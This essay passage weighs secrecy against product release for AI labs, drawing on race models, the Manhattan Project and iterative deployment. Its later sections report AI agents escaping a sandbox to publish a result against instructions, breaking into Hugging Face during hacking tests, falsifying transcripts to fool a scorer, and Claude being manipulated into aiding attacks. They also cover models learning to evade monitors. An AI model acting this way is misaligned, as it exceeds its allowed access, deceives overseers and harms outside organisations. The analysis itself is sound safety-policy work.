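The Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the atomic bomb, shows what a government can and can't hide. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes Los Alamos, where scientists designed the weapon, as a town that wasn't on any map and whose children went to school behind fences. The project cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money, roughly what Epoch thinks the Abilene data centre cost. At its peak it employed around 130,000 people, most of whom didn't know what they were making.

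Most members of Congress didn't know either. The Army paid for the project out of large wartime budgets under vague headings. Officials told only three House leaders about it in February 1944 and a few senators that June. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, asked about a huge plant in Washington State, and the secretary of war persuaded him to drop the matter. Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

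The Soviet Union found out much earlier. Its agents in Britain reported on plans for a bomb in 1941, and in February 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs began passing secrets from Los Alamos. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, searched foreign journals for reactions to his work on nuclear fission and noticed that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that their research had become secret and wrote to Stalin. The AI Futures Project essay says that Stalin was better informed about the project than Congress was, and predicts that China's leaders would likewise learn of a secret American AGI even if the American public didn't.

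A private company would find such a project harder to protect. The wartime government could censor newspapers, open its workers' mail and keep them behind fences, and many of its scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first. SSI's researchers can resign and join a competitor the next month, and California, where the company has an office, doesn't enforce most noncompete agreements. SSI also has to persuade investors that its research is worth billions. But it only has to trust about 50 people, and Flyorov's clue would be weaker today because so many AI researchers already publish little about their best work.

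Theft would also help a rival much faster than it did with the atomic bomb. Fuchs described the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union had to build reactors and processing plants before it could test a copy in August 1949. Someone who steals an AI system's weights can run the system as soon as they have enough chips.

### How long the secrets last

The evidence allows only rough guesses about how long each secret would survive.

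| Secret | From the public | From rivals and foreign states |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A year or two inside a big company; hardly any time for a start-up raising billions | Probably less |
| Scale | Often no longer than construction takes above 10 MW; years for a small project | About the same |
| Abilities | Three to nine months by usual practice; perhaps two years with no release | Months, if a capable state is looking |
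| Methods | Several years for the details | One or two years for the main idea once it clearly works |
| Weights | Indefinitely, unless someone posts them | Years from rivals; perhaps only months from a determined state |

The guess about methods is the least certain, and it matters most for SSI. The company's record suggests that a small team can keep its methods from the public for more than two years, but nobody outside the company knows whether those methods work well enough to be worth stealing. Once they do, SSI will have to hire more people, run far larger experiments and convince more investors, all of which will make the methods harder to keep secret.

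## How a release changes what rivals do

A lab that releases a product deliberately reveals some of its secrets. Rivals can see that the product works and that people want it. Investors look for other developers who can build it, and anyone with an account can collect the system's answers and train a model on them. This can make rivals faster and, if they rush, more careless.

### Google's code red

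Google could probably have released something like ChatGPT before OpenAI did. Its researchers had invented the transformer, and it had a conversational model, LaMDA, that few outsiders could use. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within about three weeks, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January the newspaper reported that, according to a company presentation, Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI and to create a "green lane" for faster approval. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of OpenAI's main backer, Microsoft, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance", referring to Google.

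Google learned from ChatGPT's release that people wanted a chatbot and that its own search business might be in danger, but it learned little about how to build one. This is the clearest example of a release making a competitor less cautious. Until then, however, Google had been cautious because a chatbot might embarrass the company, which is a much smaller worry than losing control of AGI.

ChatGPT's success also attracted newcomers. Mistral in France, xAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China all started in 2023. Some might have started anyway. The hedge fund behind DeepSeek, for example, had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before ChatGPT came out. But investors would very likely have been less generous if nobody had seen a language model do anything impressive. A closed lab can also raise money partly because of the excitement that other labs' releases create. SSI probably did, because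 its first billion dollars came from people who had watched OpenAI's products succeed.

### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI said that the model improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think, but didn't publish the training method. It also hid the model's raw reasoning and showed users a summary, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

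DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model 69 days after OpenAI previewed o1. The finished version, R1, came out on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1's preview. By DeepSeek's figures, R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 79.2 per cent for the full version of o1. DeepSeek also published the weights and described its method, so how to build a model like o1 was no longer a secret.

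It's unclear how much DeepSeek learned from o1. Seeing that the approach worked must at least have encouraged its researchers. But they were already working in this direction. In February 2024, seven months before o1, they had published the reinforcement learning algorithm they later used for R1. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek later denied that R1 had learned by copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models, though it acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model included AI-written text.

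DeepSeek also distilled R1 itself, which gives better evidence of what distillation can do. It collected about 800,000 training examples, most of them written with R1's help, and trained smaller models on them. For a model with 32 billion weights, this worked much better than large-scale reinforcement learning. The distilled model scored 72.6 per cent on the AIME, compared with 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained the same base model with reinforcement learning instead.

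A competitor can collect such examples through ordinary accounts, a problem that a lab with no users doesn't have. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic had reasons to make the problem sound serious, since these labs were its competitors and it wanted tighter limits on chip exports to China.

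All this makes it hard for a lab with products to stay far ahead. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had lagged the best models of any kind by about three months on average. A year earlier it had found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. Labs have released much stronger closed models since the 2025 estimate, so the gap may have changed. The estimate also compares only public releases, so it leaves out any models the leading labs were keeping private. And some of the followers' progress comes from work they would have done even if the leaders had released nothing.

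### A race between two teams

Rivals who know more about each other may also take more risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

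The payoffs are:

- 1 for the winner, if its AI works safely
- 1 − e for every other team in that case
- 0 for everyone after a disaster

Here e stands for enmity. A team with an e of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an e of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, ability matters a lot and skimping on safety gains a team comparatively little.

In the first case, two teams have e = 1 and μ = 2, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers s from full safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/2. But it already had a half chance of winning, and in those races it has now added a risk x of disaster, which lowers its chance of winning safely by x/2. The two effects cancel, so neither team gains by reducing safety, and both choose full safety.

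If each team knows only its own capability, c, the safety level it chooses in equilibrium is s = c/2. A weak team takes more risks because it would probably lose otherwise.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the weaker team drops every precaution. With e = 1, it gets nothing if its rival succeeds and nothing after a disaster, so it loses nothing by taking the risk. To win, the leader must then keep its safety level no higher than its lead. If its capability is 1.5 and its rival's is 1.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves it just fast enough to win, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

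| What the teams know | Disaster risk, capabilities 1.5 and 1.2 | Disaster risk, capabilities 1.5 and 0.3 | Average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 70% | 0% | 42% |

Public information greatly raises the risk when the teams are close and lowers it when they are far apart. In this example, the increase in close races outweighs the decrease in the others, so the average risk rises from 33 to 42 per cent.

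Knowing more can make teams safer in Armstrong and colleagues' model, so their summary that danger increases the more teams know is too strong even for that model. If we halve the enmity to 0.5 and set μ to 1, the average risk is 56 per cent when teams know only their own capability and 42 per cent when they know both teams' capabilities. The risk falls because teams that mind losing less take fewer risks once they learn that they are far behind.

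Keeping quiet can't bring about the safest case, in which nobody knows anything, because the lab still knows roughly how good it is. Secrecy can at most move a race from the last row of the table to the middle one.

The number of teams can matter far more than what they know. With five teams instead of two, and e = 1 and μ = 2 as before, the average risks are 60, 67 and 67 per cent, which is at least 25 points higher in every row. With five teams, making capabilities public makes almost no difference. If the model is at all realistic, ChatGPT may have done more damage by attracting new competitors than by alarming the existing ones.

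But the model relies on some strong assumptions. It assumes that the team with the highest score always wins and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Each team chooses its safety level once, precautions always reduce speed, and teams can't make agreements. The most important assumption for a decision about releases is that no team's capability changes. The model therefore covers how rivals learn a lab's strength by studying its released product, but not how they may also become stronger themselves, as anyone who downloaded R1 could.

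### When luck decides who wins

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the best-placed team always wins. They wrote about states, but the mathematics applies equally to companies. In their version, a team whose score is higher by d wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m·d))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.3, the stronger team wins 57 per cent of the time if m is 1, 86 per cent if m is 6 and over 99 per cent if m is 20.

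This changes the result about information, because public knowledge of capabilities is now more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is very decisive. In the plotted case, with an enmity of 0.9, the switch happens when decisiveness (m) is about 6. Below that, cutting corners gains a team so little that even close rivals take more care when they know they are close, and teams that discover they are far apart still compete less.

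A secretive lab should worry that rivals who can't see what it has may imagine something worse than the truth. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", but he didn't let anyone count them. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

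Secrecy has also kept rivals from racing to catch up. South Africa built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race with its neighbours, who didn't know how far behind they were. By contrast, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in October 1957, and the United States launched its first satellite less than four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the theory, so the cases don't test it. For example, Sputnik shows that a rival sped up, but not that it took more risk of a disaster.

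The risk of showing rivals a lab's progress depends on how decisive the race to AGI is, meaning how much a small lead is worth. If Sutskever is right that several very powerful AIs will appear at about the same time, a small lead is not worth much, and rivals can safely know a good deal about each other. If AI research starts to accelerate itself and the leader pulls away, a small lead could decide the outcome. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as a technology gets closer, because people become more certain about what it takes to build. Physicists were still publishing important results around 1940, when a bomb seemed a more distant prospect, but in 1942 Flyorov noticed that they had gone silent. On this account, public demonstrations were probably harmless when AI was weak and are becoming more dangerous.

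A release may also lead a follower to use a risky technology, if the product's outputs help it catch up with the leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that when competitors are only moderately hostile, or the follower isn't very capable, the follower doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

### Methods, capabilities and safety work

Labs can choose how much to disclose and to whom. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom weighs several kinds of openness separately.

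He is most worried about openness in science and code. If everyone has the same algorithms, labs differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the front and the leader has less time to be careful. Suppose a lab has a working AI but needs another six months to build and test a way of controlling it. It can take the six months if it has a year's lead, but with a one-month lead it would have to let somebody else go first. With enough competitors, at least one will probably go ahead without the safeguards. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs much more slowly than the unsafe one.

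The case for openness about capabilities is less clear, because it lets governments and the public see what is coming but can also make rivals race. Openness about safety techniques looks "unambiguously good" to Bostrom as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. He also favours openness about a lab's goals, because competitors who expect to share in the benefits have less reason to cut corners to win.

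Safety research and capability research are hard to separate in practice. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human ratings to make its models more helpful and less harmful, and the same technique made ChatGPT pleasant enough to start the rush among rivals.

Bostrom thinks the case against open science depends on timing. If advanced AI is still far off, whatever a lab publishes today will have spread anyway by the time it matters, so a lab could start open and close later. OpenAI has roughly done this. But if a lab can take back its promise of openness, the promise doesn't reassure anyone that it will share AGI.

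He also argues that if every lab had to discover everything for itself, a group's chance of winning would rise more than in proportion to its size. If the field shares its ideas, a small group might win by adding the last one needed. A small closed lab therefore does best when everyone else is open. SSI, for example, can read its competitors' papers, study their products and download the open models, and give nothing back. Only a few labs can do this at a time, because if they all did, there would be nothing to read.

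The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI from going wrong, adopted a formal policy of secrecy in 2018. Nate Soares, then its executive director, announced that most new results would stay inside the organization unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because publication would help safety in some specific way. He called this "nondisclosed-by-default" research.

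MIRI kept its research secret by default because it thought attempts to understand AI better might also show people how to build it sooner. Soares added that researchers who expect to publish may avoid pursuing an idea if it might turn out to be dangerous. If secrecy is the default, they can explore the idea first and decide later whether to publish it.

Because of the policy, outsiders couldn't correct MIRI's mistakes or build on its results, and independent researchers had to guess what the people best informed about the problem already knew. Late in 2020, MIRI acknowledged that its private research had largely failed to progress as hoped. We shouldn't blame secrecy for that, because the problem was extremely hard and most approaches to it fail. But MIRI's experience also shows that one organization's silence gives little protection, since the companies that advanced AI used different ideas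 from the ones MIRI withheld for years.

### Would rivals race anyway?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, used to think openness was bad for humanity because it would lead to an intense race, won by someone who cut corners on safety or used AGI to seize power. In the AI Futures Project essay on training AGI in secret, he says he now thinks the race is mostly happening already. He expects competitors to go about as fast as they can whether or not a lab announces its milestones, and China's government to learn of them through espionage anyway. In his view, secrecy therefore keeps the public uninformed without slowing anyone down. He argues that a serious slowdown would require countries to coordinate.

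He wants labs to report their best internal test results and let outside researchers study their models, but he doesn't want them to publish everything or let terrorists get the weights. His main reasons concern oversight and the concentration of power. He says he isn't confident about any of this.

Kokotajlo's argument that rivals are already moving as fast as they can is probably wrong if applied to 2022. Google wasn't going as fast as it could before ChatGPT, or it wouldn't have needed a code red. The argument is much more plausible now, because companies have less room to speed up. Anthropic's computing commitments, for example, are already so large that it's difficult to see what a competitor's announcement could make it do that it isn't already trying to do.

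His argument about espionage also applies better to China than to American companies, because one American lab presumably can't spy on another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Even a lab that is working as hard as possible may be working on the wrong thing, so learning from a rival's announcement which research direction paid off could save it months. The announcement may also persuade the lab's investors to pay for the enormous training run it wanted.

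Researchers who take Kokotajlo's side can reasonably reply that the people who matter in the industry mostly know what their competitors are doing, while the public can easily dismiss a rumour as hype until a company confirms it. If so, outsiders learn much more from an announcement than rivals do.

The disagreement depends on how much faster rivals would go and whether a bigger lead would make the leader more careful. Bostrom explains why a lead allows caution, but a company could use the extra time to sell more products instead. Help from one lab to another may also be good if careful labs are learning from reckless ones. The labs that spend the most on security, and so leak the least, may also spend the most on safety.

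Kokotajlo seems right that rivals would put in about the same effort either way, but that effort could still produce faster progress after a release. Competitors can copy from a model that anyone can query, while from a chart of test scores they learn only that something worked. A lab should therefore lose less of its lead by reporting capabilities without releasing the model, which is roughly how he proposes to inform the public, than by releasing a product.

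### Slowing down together

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would also prefer that, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange.

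In September Amodei went further and publicly called for the industry to pace the frontier by slowing capability growth so that safety research and institutions could catch up. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators working inside the labs, coordination within the industry and, eventually, cooperation between countries. Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon expressed support, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the American government to back international work on the tools needed for pacing. Critics answered that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

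Labs that hide their progress from one another will find it harder to slow down together, because each needs to know that the others are slowing down too.

Fudenberg and Koh show this with a model of two firms that choose how fast to develop. Safety research advances at a steady rate, g, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no risk of disaster while capabilities stay at or below the level that safety research has made safe. Above that level, there is a constant risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability (at rate α) and falls with its rival's (at rate β). Pacing means that both firms advance at the same rate as safety research.

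In the simplest version, the danger above the safe level is a fixed rate. If that rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit from racing is worth the risk, and pacing breaks down. If it is higher, each firm would rather pace than race, but only if it can count on the other to pace too.

A firm can cheat by racing in private. If there is a delay between building a model and deploying it, the rival won't notice until the delay has passed, and by then the cheat has a lead. The firms can deter this only by threatening to race once they find out, and the threat gets weaker as the delay gets longer. With one of the paper's own sets of values (g = 0.5, α = 2, β = 1 and a discount rate of 3), the formulas give these limits:

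| Danger above the safe level | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing never lasts |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any delay |

The units of time are arbitrary and don't represent months or years. But when the danger rises by half, from 0.6 to 0.9, the firms can tolerate a delay about seven times as long. When the danger is moderate, even a short period of hidden progress ruins the agreement. Racing remains a possible outcome at every delay, because a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.

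Labs also disagree about how dangerous their systems are. In the example, a firm that puts the danger at 0.4 won't pace, however good the monitoring is. The model also assumes that only deployed systems can cause a disaster, which makes internal development look safer than it is.

Faster information can occasionally backfire. In Fudenberg and Koh's Davos paper, a firm that stops developing can't start again, and its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. When the delay is very long, both firms may keep going until disaster is certain. When it is short, each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first, because it loses less by waiting. If the firms only partly trust each other, better monitoring can therefore make an early stop less likely at first, then more likely as monitoring improves further.

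Rivals would find it hard to check whether a straight-shot lab was keeping to any such agreement. OpenAI's and Anthropic's products show competitors roughly what each company could do some months earlier. SSI has released nothing in more than two years, so its competitors would have to take its word or inspect it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy. If so, labs will be hardest to check when an agreement is most urgent.

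A lab like SSI could solve part of this problem without selling anything. An evaluator working inside SSI could confirm to rivals such as Anthropic how much computing power it was using and how strong its systems were, without revealing how they worked. Rivals would then know enough to pace their own work but would have very little to copy. Anthropic has committed to accepting such evaluators, and Altman has pledged that OpenAI will do the same.

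## Whether public use makes AI systems safer

Releasing a product gives a lab's rivals something to copy, but OpenAI thinks the benefits outweigh this drawback, partly because a release makes the next system safer. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI proposed to release weaker systems first, learn from their failures while the stakes were low, and then repeat the process with stronger ones. It hoped this would leave few "one shot to get it right" situations, where a problem first appears in a system so powerful that nobody gets a second try. OpenAI also said it would significantly change its plans if the harm from releases came to outweigh the benefits.

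OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025, argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" if AI progresses through a series of increasingly useful systems, because a lab can learn from each one how to make the next one safe. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in such a series. It used to expect a sudden jump, in which case a lab could only practise for AGI by treating current systems as more dangerous than they seemed, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it at first withheld GPT-2.

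Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He thought its cautious approach to GPT-2 was already iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in stages over nine months and shared what it learned at each stage. According to Fortune (2025), he also argued that the new statement subtly biased OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. A company may be able to get such evidence only by releasing the model.

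OpenAI's argument holds only if failures become visible and the lab can fix them before they do serious harm. Lessons from weak systems must also apply to strong ones, and the lab must be able to withdraw a release.

### What users have found

Users have found faults that testers missed. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing, built on GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet launched. Within days the chatbot had threatened several users and told a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. Microsoft found that it tended to go wrong in sessions of 15 or more questions, and admitted that it hadn't fully envisioned people chatting for entertainment. The company limited conversations to five questions while it worked on the problem.

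Public use also reveals misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers it believed were backed by the Chinese state were using Claude to attack about 30 organizations. The hackers had got Claude to help by presenting the attacks as legitimate security work. Anthropic closed the accounts, warned the victims and improved its detection of such attacks, but a few of the break-ins had already succeeded.

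A lab can learn from a failure too late to help the people it harmed, even if the failure posed little risk to humanity as a whole. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users within days of releasing it, but the problem wasn't limited to that version. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people were hospitalized and three died.

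That August, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Microsoft had had problems with long conversations two and a half years earlier, when it used an OpenAI model in Bing. The faults were different, but the Bing episode was a good reason to test long conversations thoroughly.

A lab can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, though its customers may object. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company brought the old model back for paying users within days. If a lab lets people download a model's weights, it can't take them back.

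### Aircraft and Linux

Patel told Sutskever that engineers make things safer mainly by fixing what goes wrong in use. His examples were aircraft, which crash much less often per mile than they did decades ago, and the free operating system Linux, where bugs are now much harder to find. He couldn't think of another engineering field where people had made something safer mainly by thinking about how to make it safe, and he saw no reason for AGI to be different.

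The case of the Comet, the first jet airliner, partly supports Patel. Its maker tested a section of the cabin through about 18,000 pressure cycles, but in 1954 two Comets broke up in the air after roughly 1,290 and 900 flights. Engineers had earlier put the test section under unusually high pressure, which strengthened the metal and made the results misleading, and only real flights exposed the mistake.

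But the engineers didn't learn from the flights what was wrong. After the first crash they modified the aircraft to address the causes they thought likely, and the Comet returned to service. The second crash came about two weeks later. Investigators found the cause, metal fatigue, after the fleet was grounded and they tested a whole Comet in a water tank. Similarly, a lab's users can probably report that a model behaves badly but rarely explain why.

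In the AI Futures Project essay, Kokotajlo makes a related comparison with rockets. SpaceX's Starship rockets have blown up even though the company can draw on well-understood physical laws, decades of measurements and detailed simulations. Nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals a neural network will acquire in training. That supports Patel's view that thinking isn't enough. But a rocket company can find the fault after an explosion and build another rocket, while a lab that lost control of a superintelligence might not be able to try again.

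### Failures that hide

Kokotajlo considers some failures dangerous because they lead an AI system to prevent people from noticing and fixing the problem. For example, a system that behaves well because it has worked out that it is being tested, or that alters its own records, is much harder to correct than a chatbot that openly insults its users. He expects hurried development to produce many harmless failures and at least a few dangerous ones. Once AI is more capable than people and has broad access to a company's computers, he thinks a single dangerous failure could be catastrophic.

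Public use helps mainly with failures that remain visible. It can even give a lab false confidence about hidden failures, because a safe system and one waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave could both satisfy customers for years. A system could also have goals that its makers approve of only until circumstances change. Kokotajlo, for example, imagines a system that behaves well because of a false belief. Its users would have nothing to report until the system discovered the truth.

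Linux has had hidden failures too. In 2024, somebody who had spent more than two years earning trust in a small software project hid a backdoor in a tool that many Linux systems use. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it because logging in took about half a second too long. Public use exposed the problem just before it spread widely, but only because the person who hid it was slightly careless and Freund was unusually curious.

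Correcting visible failures can also make the remaining ones harder to find. If a lab penalizes a model whenever its monitors catch it cheating, the model may learn to avoid detection instead of learning not to cheat. Ajeya Cotra of METR, in her interview with Patel, recommended keeping the methods a lab uses to watch for bad behaviour separate from those it uses to reward the model. She would also rather remove training tasks that encourage cheating than keep penalizing the model for it. A lab that follows OpenAI's cycle of release and correction needs to be careful because each correction may also teach the model to hide its failures.

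MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* objects to learning as we go, arguing that if there is a decent chance superintelligence would kill everyone, people should wait to build it until they know how to avoid that. This is a strong objection to building superintelligence by trial and error, but it doesn't settle whether a lab should release a weaker system today. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. That doesn't settle the question of release either, because a lab can work with a model without releasing it.

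### Danger before release

Some of OpenAI's recent evidence for iterative deployment comes from a model that the public couldn't use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave a few staff a model that could work alone for very long periods. Staff had told it to report one result only on Slack, but the instructions for the contest it was working on called for a public submission. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then published the result.

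OpenAI quickly took the submission down, but competitors had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. So even a lab that isn't releasing anything may be unable to take back something others have seen.

OpenAI suspended access to the model after this and other incidents. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long jobs and added a monitor that could pause the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. This is good evidence that real use reveals faults that tests miss. But the users were OpenAI's own staff, so a closed lab could have found and fixed the same faults.

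In this account, published on 20 July 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards since restoring access. The same day, it discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had been testing several models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. The agents weren't supposed to have access to the internet or to each other, but they found a way to get both. OpenAI had never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage.

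Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls this the first known case of a company losing control of its AIs so badly that they did things that would be a serious felony if a human did them.

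Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. It knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model they ran on, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's security alert came three days later.

Evidence of the failure had been available for weeks. The first unauthorized message dates from 12 May, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed some of the activity later that month. In early July the security team rebuilt the system the agents were misusing, which accidentally erased their messages, and testing resumed. The leaders handling that problem didn't know that the agents had been communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

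OpenAI had better protections than it used in these tests. It later found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls could make the model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during the tests. OpenAI also monitored its models' reasoning in much of its other work, but not here. It estimates that the monitoring it had by late August, after improving it with hindsight, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The unreleased model was more dangerous partly because nobody was preparing it for customers. A lab that never expects to have customers would need another reason to build such protections and keep using them.

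OpenAI also used what it learned to change how it trains and tests its models. Its models had never solved 198 of the ExploitGym tasks, some of which were impossible, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI now trains its models to stop and report a broken task instead of trying increasingly risky ways around it. It requires monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in reinforcement learning or testing. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the work.

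Some of the agents' behaviour was the kind of failure that is hard to detect. The agents wrongly believed that ExploitGym's automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsifications. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but people rely on the same transcripts. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, isn't sure that there will be another warning this clear, because later agents may be better at hiding what they did.

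Other labs have had the same problem. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organizations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

These incidents are strong evidence that an unreleased model can still do harm, but much weaker evidence that releasing it would have been safer. Customers would have had the version with more safeguards, but some would have tried to misuse it. OpenAI's published account of what went wrong gave other labs a chance to fix their own tests, which should slightly raise h, the chance that things go well if another company builds AGI first.

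### More time, fewer testers

A closed lab has no launch date to meet. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had limited the safety testing of GPT-4o to about a week to keep to its schedule. A lab without a product can spend a year on the same work if its investors and rivals allow it. It also doesn't have to worry about criminals signing up as customers and misusing its models. But companies with products can take their time too. OpenAI spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before launching it.

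The closed lab's main problem is that few people use its system. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model does something dangerous in one out of ten million conversations, and that each staff member or researcher has 40 conversations with it a day. The smaller the group, the longer it would take on average for someone to encounter the dangerous behavior.

| Who uses the model | Conversations a day | How often the fault appears |
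|---|---|---|
| 50 staff | 2,000 | Once in about 14 years |
| 10,000 outside researchers | 400,000 | Once in 25 days |
| Customers of a popular product | 1 billion | 100 times a day |

A closed lab can narrow the gap by having AI play the users. With enough chips, it could run millions of conversations a day, and people looking for faults find them faster than ordinary users do. But simulated users mostly do what the lab thought to simulate. The Bing chatbot's testers could easily have held longer conversations if they had realized the public would.

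Variety matters more as models take on longer jobs, because a job that lasts for days can unfold in an enormous number of ways. Patel suggested to Cotra that letting a situation play out may be the only way to learn how a model will behave in it. OpenAI also concedes that its tests will never perfectly match actual use.

Customers aren't ideal testers either, because they get a new model late. Patel noted that Anthropic's staff were using its Fable model as early as February 2026, months before the public could. Any danger to the company itself, such as agents tampering with its research, would have started before the public release.

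A closed lab also has to learn from the public eventually. Sutskever expects even a straight shot to superintelligence to end in a gradual release. If he's right, SSI will learn what real users do about as many months after launch as it would have under OpenAI's policy, but with a superintelligence instead of a chatbot. I think this is the best safety argument against the straight shot.

### Ten thousand outside researchers

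A lab could get many of the benefits of public use by giving outside researchers access to an unreleased model. Kokotajlo proposes that labs give at least 10,000 outside researchers heavily monitored access to every model they still use internally, but not to the weights. For SSI, 10,000 researchers would be 200 for every employee. He estimates that this access and other openness measures would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking the labs' safety arguments and studying their models. He accepts that hostile groups would learn some things sooner, but thinks people exaggerate the harm.

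Even a few outsiders can learn a lot about companies' internal models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but couldn't make it very robust. Four months after METR's assessment, hundreds of agents in the Hugging Face attack worked for days on a project that nobody had approved, though this wasn't quite a rogue deployment because OpenAI's staff had launched them.

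Outsiders also improved the explanation of that attack. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's data. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. A lab that tried to prevent another attack only by hiding its answers better would therefore have left the agents' main reason for attacking in place.

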